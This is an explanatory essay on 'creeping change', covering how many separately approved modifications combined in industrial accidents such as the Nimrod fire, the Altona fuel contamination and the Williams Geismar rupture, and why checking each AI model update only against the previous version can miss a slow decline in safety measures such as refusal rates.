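# Cumulative creep: how many small changes add up in hazardous plants and AI models

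## What creeping change is and how changes are normally reviewed

Creeping change happens when small changes add up to a significant one that nobody assessed as a whole. Safety engineers in the oil, gas and chemical industries use the term for dangers that build up in a plant over years. Something similar could happen with AI models, because developers alter a released model many times and commonly judge each new version against the one before it.

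In an invented example, a plant's reactor gives off 750 kilowatts of heat at full output, and its cooling system can remove 1,000. If the heat exceeds the cooling, the temperature climbs, the reaction speeds up and the vessel may burst. The plant therefore opens with 250 kilowatts of spare cooling capacity. Over eight years its engineers propose ten changes, and a competent reviewer approves every one.

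| Change | Margin used (kW) | Margin left (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise the feed rate by about 5 percent | 40 | 210 |
| 2. Switch to a more active catalyst | 30 | 180 |
| 3. Connect a second unit to the cooling-water main | 35 | 145 |
| 4. Fit a slightly smaller cooling-water pump | 20 | 125 |
| 5. Let the feed arrive a few degrees warmer | 25 | 100 |
| 6. Use a cheaper water treatment that leaves more scale | 15 | 85 |
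| 7. Use a more concentrated feed | 30 | 55 |
| 8. Mix some warmer, recycled water into the cooling supply | 20 | 35 |
| 9. Slow the cooling-tower fans to save power | 20 | 15 |
| 10. Raise the feed rate again, by about 3 percent | 25 | −10 |

No single change reduced cooling capacity by more than 4 percent of the original. Each reviewer compared how the plant ran that day with how it would run after the change, found a small difference, and approved the change. Nobody broke a rule. The tenth change used less of the margin than the first, though an investigator might blame the tenth approval.

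### Hazard studies, safety cases and management of change

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the heat in this reactor. A safety margin is the gap between a plant's operating conditions and the conditions in which it fails. The reactor's margin was 250 kilowatts on opening day.

Companies look for hazards in their plants by carrying out hazard studies. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, calls such a study a "process hazard analysis", which its *Guidelines for Revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis* (2023) defines as an organized effort to identify and evaluate the hazards of a process so that people can control them. One common form is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024). A team of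 designers, operators and maintenance staff divides the plant into sections and examines them one at a time. Prompts such as "no flow" or "more pressure" help the team imagine how a section might depart from its design. For each departure, the team records the causes, the consequences and any safeguards.

A safety case is the written argument, with evidence, that a plant is safe enough to run. The operator usually prepares it for a regulator, and some industries call it a safety report. Hazard studies supply much of the evidence. Safety cases and hazard studies describe the plant as it was when they were written, so the operator also needs a way to handle later changes.

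That is the job of management of change, the formal procedure by which a plant reviews and approves a proposed modification before making it. The explosion at Flixborough, England, in 1974 drew the industry's attention to the need for such control, as the safety engineer Trevor Kletz (2003), in *The Management of Organisational Change*, recalls. In the United States the procedure is now law for plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Under the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), an employer must address five matters before any change:

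- the technical basis for it
- its impact on safety and health
- the operating procedures it alters
- how long it will last
- who has to authorize it

The employer then trains the affected staff and corrects the plant's safety information to match.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as one that "satisfies the design specification". Swapping a worn pump for an identical one, for example, needs no review. The exemption is sensible because a plant replaces parts constantly, but it is reliable only if the specification is complete. If the specification for the invented plant's cooling-water pump listed pipe size and pressure rating but not flow, the smaller pump would count as a replacement in kind and nobody would review change 4.

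### How developers change a released AI model

The behaviour of a large language model depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on text and other data. An update is any deliberate change the developer makes to the system after release. Updates often involve further training, in which the developer supplies new examples or rewards some answers over others, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters. Because the model uses the same parameters for every task, training meant to improve its spreadsheets can also change how it answers a question about explosives.

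A developer can also leave the parameters alone and edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Another option is to adjust the safeguard filters, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Loosening a filter because it keeps blocking chemistry homework changes the safety of the whole system, even though the model stays the same.

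Developers check a new version with evaluations, which are sets of tasks or questions with a method of scoring the results. A simple one might give the model 1,000 dangerous requests and count the refusals. Evaluations serve roughly the same purpose as hazard studies, but a hazard study team uses drawings and known physical limits to reason about failures that have never happened, while an evaluation samples what the model does. If the model refuses 98 percent of the 1,000 requests, sampling error alone makes the true refusal rate uncertain by about a percentage point either way, and no design drawing shows the point at which the model becomes unsafe.

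### Two meanings of creeping change

The usual definition of creeping change comes from the Health and Safety Laboratory, the research arm of Britain's safety regulator. *Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015) describes small changes that add up but are "gradual, unseen and not planned", so nobody carries out a hazard study or a risk assessment. One of its examples is corrosion in a temporary refuge on an offshore platform. The refuge, a shelter meant to protect workers from fire for up to an hour, had rusted until it could no longer carry its own weight and stood propped on blocks. Working practices can change in the same way. Staff find an official procedure outdated or awkward and start using an informal one, which new starters then learn as normal.

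Some deliberate changes resemble this group because they never go through review. *A Hidden Risk* (2025), by the consultancy Primatech, lists several, including spare parts that are "similar but not identical" to the originals and small increases in alarm settings. Its first remedy is to put even small adjustments through management of change.

That remedy would not have helped the invented plant, where all ten changes went through it. Near the end of their list of types, Goff and colleagues briefly note that several managed changes can also cause creeping change by interacting, if reviewers do not examine the effects carefully. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) likewise includes "many or cumulative" managed changes among its examples, especially where their interaction is unclear. So the term covers both deterioration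 that nobody decided on and the accumulation of changes that were each approved, although the published definition describes only the deterioration.

The approved decisions matter more for AI models, because a model's stored parameters stay the same if its developer leaves them alone. When they do change, somebody has usually chosen the change and tested the result. The lessons from plants that apply to models must therefore come mainly from changes that people reviewed.

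### Why a working review can miss the total

All five matters in the American rule concern the change under review. An employer can address each of them honestly without ever considering how the change adds to earlier ones. Advice on making reviews more thorough can reinforce this focus on single changes. Olsen (2021), in *Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment for Smaller Changes*, tells reviewers to break a project into its individual changes and assess every one, because a vague title or a loose description can hide a dangerous item. This is good advice for catching a bad change, but none of the changes in the invented plant was bad on its own.

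Smaller changes also tend to get less scrutiny. In *Plant modification / Change procedures*, Britain's regulator, HSE, expects written rules for deciding what level of HAZOP, "if any", a modification needs, based partly on the extent of the change. Ireland's regulator goes by consequences. Under the HSA's *Guidance on 'Significant Modifications' Under the COMAH Regulations* (2023), an operator only has to log a modification if preliminary analysis finds no larger accident zone, nobody newly exposed and no increased risk. Olsen wants the same method of hazard review for every process change, whatever its size, even if reviewing a single component takes only an hour or two. But a full review of change 6 would still have correctly found a loss of 15 kilowatts, which would not have alarmed the reviewers.

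The employer must correct the safety information after each change, so the next reviewer works from documents that match the real plant. This matters because people get hurt when they rely on old drawings. But an up-to-date drawing doesn't show how much the plant has changed over time unless somebody keeps the older versions and compares them.

Reviewers do sometimes consider changes together. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) revised the American rule on alterations to reactors, a few commenters proposed doing so when one change makes another necessary, when several address the same problem, or when all belong to one project. Changes to a catalyst and a cooling-tower fan, made years apart by different departments, meet none of these criteria. HSE warns that a change may affect distant parts of the plant and advises reviewers to consider the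 whole plant. This helps them find such connections, but they are still tracing the effects of a single change. Checking that each part meets its own standard is not enough either. Kletz cites a demonstration from 1880 that a chain can fail when its strength is at the bottom of the permitted range and its load is at the top.

A periodic hazard study of the whole plant may often pick up what single reviews miss, but there is a little evidence that it does not pick up everything. For *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology*, Goff and Holroyd (2017) spent a day looking for creeping changes in one module of a gas terminal that had recently updated its HAZOP. They found fewer potential issues than at their other two test sites, but some problems were still connected with changes made to solve other problems. They give no count, so the case shows only that a recent study can miss some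 problems.

### What to compare a new version with

Reviewers of a changed plant or model can choose between several points of reference, and the choice largely decides whether they will notice creep.

Previous-version comparison sets the new state against the state just before the change. It takes little effort and shows well what a particular change did, but the reference point moves with each accepted change. The American nuclear rule comes close to this form. Under the eCFR, a reactor operator needs a licence amendment if a change would cause more than a "minimal" increase in the frequency of an accident already covered in the plant's safety analysis report "as updated". Once the operator has written an accepted change into the report, the next comparison can start from the revised text. The wording that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced in 1999 was stricter, requiring approval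 if the probability of an accident "may be increased" at all. Small increases can accumulate, so a reviewer who accepts them has to consider how many there are. Accepting no increase avoids this problem, at least on paper.

A fixed baseline is a version that somebody assessed in full and kept as the reference for all later versions. The invented plant had lost half its opening-day margin after only four changes, and a reviewer using opening day as the baseline would have seen the loss. If the operator also records every change since then, the reference becomes a cumulative baseline, and a reviewer can see both the total difference and which changes caused it. The table above is such a record. A large difference from the baseline is a reason to look more closely, but not necessarily a danger, since some changes make a plant safer.

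With an absolute limit, reviewers judge whether the new state is acceptable in itself, regardless of earlier changes. The HSA works this way once a modification is significant enough for detailed analysis. It regards a yearly risk of death below one in a million as broadly acceptable. For people on the site, it tolerates a risk between one in a million and one in ten thousand, provided that the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. Above that, it refuses the modification unless the change reduces a risk that is already too high. In the invented plant, the limit is that heat must not exceed cooling. A reviewer who recalculated the whole balance each time would have stopped change 10 but passed change 9, which left a margin of 15 kilowatts out of the original 250, because an absolute limit gives no warning as the margin shrinks. The HSA's tolerable band for people on site spans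 a factor of a hundred, so a plant's risk could rise a long way within it, though the operator would have to justify the risk at each significant step.

The comparison also depends on whether a safeguard is weakening or a hazard is growing. Of the 260 kilowatts that the ten changes used up, 110 came from weaker cooling and 150 from a hotter reaction. AI models have both problems. A model may refuse slightly fewer dangerous requests after each update, or each version may be slightly better at finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Reviewers who check whether a new version has become worse can notice the first change if it is large enough to measure. They may see the second as an improvement, because programmers can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, and developers usually want higher scores on programming tests. An unchanged filter that was adequate for the earlier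 model may then be too weak for the later one.

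## How separately reviewed changes combined in past accidents

Investigators have documented several accidents in which one change invalidated an assumption behind another, though real accidents rarely unfold as neatly as the one in the invented plant. The three described here involved an aircraft, an oil refinery and a petrochemical plant. In each, people had chances to notice the danger before it did any harm.

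### The Nimrod's hot-air duct

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a four-engined patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that no automatic extinguisher covered (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the independent inquiry, whose report the government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary, which a training company reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, he traced the accident to design flaws that engineers introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

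The flaw from 1969 was a pipe called the cross-feed duct. Crews could shut down an engine in flight and restart it with hot air from another engine, which the duct carried across the aircraft at around 400 degrees Celsius. The duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay where leaked fuel could pool, according to an article on the crash in JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. The designers insulated the duct heavily, and the danger was brief because the duct carried hot air only when an engine was starting.

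In about 1979, a new version of the Nimrod, the MR2, carried more electronic equipment, so engineers added a cooling unit called the supplementary conditioning pack. It ran on hot air from the same duct. According to a BBC News report on the inquest, the hot pipe should not have been a problem while crews used it only to start engines, but that was no longer its only use once the pack was installed.

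In 1982, the RAF equipped its Nimrods to refuel in the air for the Falklands War, and engineers fitted a permanent version in about 1989. Before 1982, ground crews filled the tanks, so any overflow would have happened on the ground. Refuelling in the air meant that a tank could overflow in flight, while the duct was hot. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel that burned most likely came from such an overflow, although a leak from a pipe coupling remained a realistic possibility, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

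An engineer who compared the refuelling system only with the aircraft as it was a year earlier would have seen the hot duct as a normal feature. To recognise the danger, the engineer had to know that the duct had once been cold for most of a flight, or examine the whole bay afresh. The Nimrod is an imperfect example of harmless changes adding up, because Haddon-Cave counted the original duct as a flaw in its own right, and a leaking coupling could have fed a fire without any refuelling equipment.

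Leaks were becoming more common. In 1983 the Nimrod fleet had about 10 fuel leaks a year. By 2006 the average was about 40, although the RAF had fewer Nimrods and had closed one of their two British bases. SPE, the society that publishes JPT, reports a sevenfold rise in leaks per thousand flying hours, from 0.5 in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000. The two measures need not conflict, because they cover different years and a smaller fleet probably flew fewer hours. The Nimrod Review records in its chapter on organizational causes that nobody monitored the trend or analysed past failures of the ducts. Mechanics can repair every leak correctly and still not notice the increase, because it shows up only when somebody compares this year's count with one from long ago.

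### Why the Nimrod's safety case missed the hazard

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the defence research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case covered the whole aircraft, so reviewing modifications one at a time was not why it failed. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a suitable assessment would have identified the risks that the modifications, including the refuelling system, had introduced.

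Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", according to an extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* page. Army Technology reported that Air Commodore George Baber told the inquest that a hazard assessment could have identified the fault, but that people had made mistakes in it.

Haddon-Cave largely blamed a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. But a long safe record is weaker evidence than it looks if the machine has changed during that time, as the Nimrod had. When work on the safety case began, the permanent refuelling system was only about 12 years old, so much of the record came from aircraft without it.

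### The contaminated aviation fuel

Nobody was hurt in the Australian case, where the important changes came weeks apart. On 21 December 1999 a small Cessna lost power just after take-off from Moorabbin airport, near Melbourne, and the pilot landed on the grass beyond the runway. Mechanics found a sticky black substance in the carburettor. On 10 January 2000 the aviation regulator grounded every aircraft that might have used the same fuel. The journalist Paul Phelan reported at the time that the order affected up to 5,000 aircraft, more than half the country's small piston-engined planes.

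The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Systemic Investigation into Fuel Contamination* (2001) traced the fuel to Mobil's Altona refinery in Melbourne. The refinery made the main ingredient of aviation gasoline by combining two lighter hydrocarbons, with sulfuric acid as the catalyst. Some acid stayed in the product, so the refinery washed the product with caustic, an alkaline solution, and then with water. Any remaining acid could corrode the distillation tower downstream. To protect the tower, a contractor injected Neutramine D, which contains the alkaline chemical ethylene diamine. Mobil expected any surplus to dissolve in water and leave with it at the top of the tower.

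Mobil had adopted Neutramine D in April 1991, before the refinery had a formal management-of-change procedure. Engineers checked that the product slowed corrosion and did not leave harmful salt deposits. They assumed that the surplus ethylene diamine would move into water. Most of it does, but a little stays in the fuel, and nobody ran a practical test to see how much.

The trouble in 1999 began with the refinery's caustic wash, which had two pumps to circulate the caustic so that one could take over if the other failed. In August one pump started to vibrate heavily, and staff monitored it more closely. In September the other lost flow because of a damaged impeller (the rotating part that drives the liquid), and staff removed it for overhaul. The vibrating pump ran alone until 2 November, when it exceeded its limits.

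Staff then connected a smaller pump that normally did a different job. They knew it would reduce the flow of caustic below the alarm limit of 200 cubic metres a day. The refinery's manual had two conflicting instructions for a complete loss of flow and none for a flow that was too low. The engineers discussed how the smaller pump might affect the rest of the process and product quality. They did not use the company's formal change procedure, although company documents recommended it when a new pump was not identical to the old one.

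With less caustic, more acid reached the tower. The contractor, who had to keep water from the tower within a set range of acidity, raised the dose of Neutramine D from about 10 millilitres a minute to 50. The refinery's process engineer accepted the increase, partly because the refinery had used similar doses before. The overhauled pump returned on 5 November, but five days later staff found a leaking valve in the caustic system and bypassed it. Even with the pump at full output, the caustic flow did not return to its normal range until 20 November.

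A weaker wash led to more acid, which led to a higher dose of ethylene diamine in a process that was no longer removing it properly. Traces stayed in the fuel and reacted with copper and brass parts in aircraft to form the black substance. The finished fuel passed Mobil's usual specification tests, but none of them could detect ethylene diamine at such low concentrations.

The investigators concluded that Mobil could have managed any one of the changes effectively, but had no effective way to identify their possible combined effects. They also noticed that the faults made the process harder to understand. An acid analyser was sometimes out of action, a corrosion probe had stopped working, and staff were manually adjusting some flows that a computer normally controlled. Each fault therefore left the operators with less information for dealing with the next.

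The high dose in 1999 was probably not enough to cause the contamination by itself. In September 1998 the contractor had also injected a high dose, 40 millilitres a minute for a week, and the refinery had made aviation gasoline during part of that time without widespread contamination. The ATSB thought the process had probably removed the chemical more efficiently in 1998 because conditions were different. Rain may also have got into a storage tank and washed some of the chemical out.

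Of the three cases, this one most resembles the invented plant, because a process lost its safety margin in steps that people dealt with separately. But several of the steps were breakdowns or temporary repairs. The only lasting modification that mattered was the switch to Neutramine D eight years earlier.

### The valves at Williams Geismar

The third accident followed a single modification and more than a decade of reviews. On 13 June 2013 a vessel burst at the Williams company's petrochemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana. Two workers died, and 167 people reported injuries. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates such accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed the history in *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016).

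The vessel was a reboiler, which heats a distillation column. Hot water ran through tubes inside it and boiled the liquid propane around them. When the plant opened in 1967, the column had two reboilers that always ran together. There were no valves between them and the column, so a pressure relief valve on top of the column protected all three.

Dirt gradually clogged the reboilers, and workers had to shut down the whole column to clean them. In 2001 Williams installed valves so that one reboiler could run while the other stood clean and ready. The new valves could also cut off the standby reboiler from the relief valve. If propane got into the isolated reboiler and somebody then turned on the hot water, the liquid would expand with no way to escape.

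Williams had many opportunities to find this hazard:

| Date | Review or action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | Safety check before restarting the unit | Staff left key questions unanswered, including one about pressure relief |
| March–April 2001 | Management-of-change review, begun after the restart | Six departments filled in a checklist and saw no need for a hazard study |
| 2001 | Hazard study of the process area | The team considered closed valves but expected only a minor upset |
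| 2006 | Next hazard study | The team spotted the danger and recommended locking open a valve on each reboiler |
| 2008 | Contractor's study of the relief valves | An engineer warned Williams by email, and Williams relied on its existing plan to lock the valves |
| January 2010 | Follow-up to the 2006 study | Williams marked the work complete, but staff had locked open a valve only on the running reboiler |
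| 2011 | Next hazard study | The team trusted the records and listed both reboilers as protected |
| May 2012 | Correction to the plant drawing | A records coordinator noted that only the running reboiler had a locked valve, and managers closed the matter |

The 2006 team understood the danger, but the 2011 team had worse information. It used the company's tracking system to find out what had changed, but the system contained an error, and nobody went to look at the valves. The team rated a burst from excess pressure as "improbable", partly because it relied on a lock that did not exist.

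The error seems to have started with the contractor who led the 2006 study, who believed that both reboilers still operated at the same time, as they had before 2001. On that assumption, locking a valve open on each made sense. The staff who carried out the recommendation knew that one reboiler was always idle, and it would have been unusual to leave an idle vessel open to the process. The CSB thought this probably explained why they locked only one valve open. Nobody put the locks through management of change, which would have been another chance to notice the error.

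Propane collected in the standby reboiler at some point during the 16 months before the accident, perhaps through a leaking valve. On the morning of 13 June, a supervisor investigating a drop in hot water flow probably opened the water valves on the standby reboiler. The reboiler burst about three minutes later. The pressure inside had reached at least 674 pounds per square inch, in a vessel with a maximum working pressure of 300.

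The changes in the invented plant were minor, but the investigators called both the new valves and the locks at Geismar "significant" changes. They thought a formal hazard study of the valves in 2001 would have been the best opportunity to find the problem. A careful review of that one modification could have prevented the accident, even if nobody had added up a series of changes. Mistakes in reviewing the valves did accumulate, because later reviewers relied on what earlier ones had recorded.

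### How the changes combined

The most common pattern in these accidents is interaction, in which one change alters the conditions that made another acceptable. The Nimrod's conditioning pack kept the duct hot, and the refuelling system made a fuel overflow possible near it. At Altona, the smaller caustic pump made a high dose of Neutramine D necessary and probably made it harder to remove. Adding up the effects of the changes, as the table for the invented plant does, would not have revealed either problem. A reviewer would have had to check whether the assumptions behind each earlier approval were still true.

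Altona is the only one of the three accidents in which people used up a margin step by step. The refinery began with two full-sized caustic pumps, went down to one that was already vibrating, and ended with a smaller substitute. Each arrangement kept the process running, so the shrinking reserve was easy to overlook. None of the three accidents followed a long series of small, lasting changes, each approved by competent reviewers. The invented plant shows that such a series is possible in principle, but these investigations provide less evidence for it than for interaction between changes.

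Inaccurate documents were most harmful at Geismar. The 2001 hazard study found that the plant drawings did not show the new valves. The 2011 study recorded locks that staff had never fitted. Such errors are a serious problem for anyone comparing a plant with its earlier state, because the comparison relies on records of both. After the accident, Williams began checking its drawings against the equipment before each hazard study.

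People can also get used to a warning sign. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. When a departure from the standard causes no harm, the people who see it gradually accept it, and the next departure looks ordinary. The Nimrod's leaks fit this description. The decision at Altona to run the caustic wash with an alarm active may fit it too, since the investigators warned that frequent alarms can make operators less sensitive to them.

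Two better-known accidents followed a similar course. Insulating foam had struck the space shuttle on many flights, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003, a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing, and seven astronauts died. At BP's Texas City refinery, managers had come to accept temporary trailers close to hazardous equipment. An explosion there in 2005 killed 15 workers in or near the trailers.

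Normalization can also distort the review of deliberate changes. Once people regard a fault as normal, they judge the next change against a baseline that includes it. At Altona, earlier high doses helped to justify another one, even though the rest of the process had changed.

### What the cases can and cannot prove

Investigators work backwards from an accident, knowing which assumption failed, so they can pick out the few changes that mattered from everything else that happened over the years. The engineers at the time didn't know which assumption would fail, and they had many possible interactions to consider. Ten changes can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred changes in 4,950. The link between a cooling unit from 1979 and a refuelling system from 1989 is obvious after a fire, but beforehand it was one of many possible links.

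The cases are also a biased sample, because nobody usually writes a report when a plant makes 50 changes and nothing goes wrong. Even the accident reports include periods of harmless operation, such as Altona's week of high doses in 1998 and the Geismar plant's 12 years with the new valves. These periods show that a dangerous combination can exist for a long time before anything happens. Counting only accidents would therefore miss many dangerous combinations, but counting every long sequence of changes as dangerous would exaggerate the problem.

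For these reasons, nobody can use the three investigations to work out how often approved changes combine into a serious hazard. The creeping-change trials by Goff and Holroyd come closer to useful evidence, because they did not start from an accident. But the trials covered only three sites, which is too few to give a rate, and the potential issues found there may never lead to an accident.

Accumulation is also hard to separate from poor reviewing. Williams reviewed its valves after it had started using them, Mobil's engineers bypassed their own change procedure, and the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case made serious mistakes. Better individual reviews might have prevented all three accidents. The strongest evidence that accumulation is a separate problem comes from Altona, where the investigators found that each change was manageable but nobody had an effective way to judge them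 together. Even there, the investigators thought a proper change review of the caustic system would have made people more likely to consider contamination.

A sounder estimate would start with a group of plants chosen before anyone knew which would have accidents. Researchers could take each plant's last full hazard study, list every change approved since then, and ask a new team to assess the plant in its current state. They could count how often the team found a serious hazard that no single review had recorded, and check whether a better review of any one change would have found it.

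## Why comparing each version with the last one misses slow decline

Most of the changes in those accidents did harm by interacting with each other, and it takes engineering knowledge to foresee such interactions. A steady decline on a single measure is simpler, and arithmetic is enough to show how comparing each version with the last one misses it. Statisticians who work on drug trials and medical software have simulated this problem in some detail.

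### Losses within the tolerance add up

Suppose an AI model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests on release. Its developer accepts an update if the refusal rate falls by no more than 1 percentage point from the previous version. That limit is the tolerance, the largest decline a reviewer accepts as "not meaningfully worse". Suppose also that each update lowers the rate by half a point and, for now, that the developer can measure the rate perfectly.

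| After update | Refusals (%) | Failures (%) | Loss since previous version (points) | Loss since release (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 98.0 | 2.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 96.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 92.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

All twelve updates pass, each with half the tolerance to spare. By the end, refusals have fallen to 92 percent, and the share of harmful requests that the model answers has quadrupled from 2 to 8 percent. If the developer had compared each update with the original release, using the same 1-point tolerance, the third would have failed.

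Every update can pass a comparison with the previous version while the total decline grows large, because "not meaningfully worse than" is not transitive. A transitive relation carries along a chain, so if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, then Ann is taller than Carol. "About as tall as" is not transitive, because everyone in a long line can be within a centimetre of their neighbour while the people at the two ends differ by half a metre. Similarly, if the tolerance is m, k updates can lose up to k × m in total without failing any comparison, so the developer in the example could have lost 12 points.

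The real limit therefore depends on how often the developer updates the model. With a 1-point tolerance, a company that releases one update a year can lose at most 1 point a year, while one that updates monthly can lose 12. The limit also depends on how engineers divide up their work. A change that lowers the score by 3 points fails if they release it whole but passes if they release it in three equal parts, even if nobody split it to get round the review.

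With a tighter tolerance of 0.4 points, the developer would have rejected every update in the table. But a series of smaller losses could still pass, and checking a smaller tolerance takes a much larger test.

### Sampling noise hides small losses

Real evaluations have sampling error. Suppose each update now costs only 0.2 points, and the developer tests every version on a fresh random sample of 1,000 harmful prompts. The developer flags an update if the drop is so large that an unchanged model would show it only 5 percent of the time. The chance of flagging a real loss is roughly:

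chance of a flag = Φ(d ÷ SE − 1.645), where SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true refusal rates of the old and new versions, d is the difference between them, and n is the number of prompts per version. SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve, and 1.645 is the cut-off that gives a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

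For the first update, p₁ is 0.98, p₂ is 0.978 and n is 1,000. The standard error is 0.64 percentage points, more than three times the 0.2-point loss. Dividing 0.2 by 0.64 gives 0.31, and Φ(0.31 − 1.645) is about 9 percent. The developer would flag this harmful update 9 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a harmless one.

After twenty such updates, refusals have fallen from 98 percent to 94 percent. A comparison between the first and last versions has a standard error of 0.87 points, so the 4-point loss is 4.6 standard errors, and the same test would flag it more than 99 percent of the time. Comparing each version with the first would probably have exposed the decline much earlier. By the tenth update, when the total loss was 2 points, the chance of a flag was already about 84 percent.

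The developer who compared only neighbouring versions would have raised an average of 1.6 flags over the twenty updates, compared with one for a model that never changed. Few people would notice a decline from that difference. A running total of the twenty differences the developer had already measured would have shown the decline, because they add up to the difference between the first score and the last.

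Larger tests help, but the developer would need about 64,000 prompts per version to catch a single 0.2-point loss four times out of five.

### Testing both versions on the same prompts

An easier improvement is to give both versions the same prompts. Some prompts are harder to refuse than others, and with separate samples one version may get more of the hard ones by chance. With shared prompts, both versions get the same hard ones. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test counts only the "flips", which are prompts where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the versions are equally good, about half the flips should favor each one.

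The standard error then becomes roughly √(f ÷ n), where f is the share of prompts that flip. Suppose 1 percent of the harmful prompts flip: the new version answers 0.6 percent that the old one refused, and refuses 0.4 percent that the old one answered. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.32 points, half of what it was. The developer now needs about 15,500 prompts to catch the 0.2-point loss four times out of five, a quarter of the earlier number. The size of this reduction depends on the flip rate, which the developer has to measure.

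Kübler and colleagues tried the method on compressed copies of open models, which take fewer computing resources to run but may be less accurate. Using about 20,000 questions, they detected an accuracy loss of only 0.3 percentage points in one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model. When they ran one unchanged model twice, 1.3 percent of its scores flipped between right and wrong, because small rounding errors can alter an answer. Flips are therefore weak evidence of decline unless more go from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

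To save money, they suggest removing questions whose answers are unlikely to flip. That makes sense for comparing one copy with its original, but it could be risky for a long series of updates. A prompt that every recent version refuses easily adds nothing to the next comparison, but it may reveal a large change ten versions later.

A more precise test doesn't solve the problem of comparing each version only with the last one. If the developer tolerates a loss of 1 point and measures a loss of exactly 0.2 points, the update passes.

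### "No harm found" and "shown to be safe enough"

Under the flagging rule above, the developer accepts an update unless they find evidence of harm. Under a stricter rule, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test, the developer accepts it only if they can show that any loss is within the tolerance. A small, noisy test makes harm harder to find, so more bad updates pass the flagging rule. It also makes it harder to show that any loss is within the tolerance, so fewer updates of any kind pass the stricter rule.

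*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated an update that made one of 32 skills worse by slightly more than the tolerance, with 512 test examples for each skill. The "no harm found" rule accepted the update in 99.7 percent of trials, and the non-inferiority test accepted it in 2.6 percent. The first rule missed the harm more often with 32 skills than with one, because avoiding false alarms across all 32 required stronger evidence of harm on each.

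The stricter rule can reject many harmless updates. With separate samples of 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 1 point, a new version with the same refusal rate as the old one would pass only about 48 percent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues tried a cautious form of the test on small networks that read handwritten digits, it rejected every proposed update, including some that had improved average accuracy. The test used only 35 to 37 examples of each digit.

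Even the stricter rule controls only one step at a time. In an appendix, the paper warns that "individually tolerated decreases can move far below the original model". It lists possible remedies, including a fixed reference and a limit on the total loss, but does not test them.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical statisticians met this problem, which they call bio-creep, before AI developers did. When a good treatment already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. They may accept a slightly less effective drug if it is safer or easier to take. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how that drug can then become the comparator for the next generation of trials, so that effectiveness declines over time.

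*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the same concern about coronary stents and artificial valves, whose manufacturers may test each generation only against the one before.

It is less clear how often bio-creep happens. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of eleven trials, one against a placebo and then ten against an existing drug, and ran each series 1,000 times under many conditions. When a drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, at most 6 percent of the series led to the approval of a drug that was little or no better than a placebo. When the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from 95 percent to 45 percent, that figure rose to as much as 16 percent. They concluded that bio-creep was rare unless the effect of the existing drug changed between trials.

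That is reassuring for drugs, but it applies poorly to AI updates, because the simulated trials had two protections that ordinary comparison with the previous version lacks. First, a new drug had to keep at least half of the old drug's estimated benefit over a placebo, which tied every trial to the first. Second, in the main simulations, an approved drug became the next comparator only if its estimated effect was higher than the old one's.

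Most of the simulations also drew new drugs from a fixed pool, whereas a developer usually builds an update from the previous version. In one variation that was closer to this, new drugs were slightly worse, on average, than the current standard. In one setting where the share of responsive patients was also falling, the proportion of series in which an ineffective drug was approved rose from zero to 23 percent.

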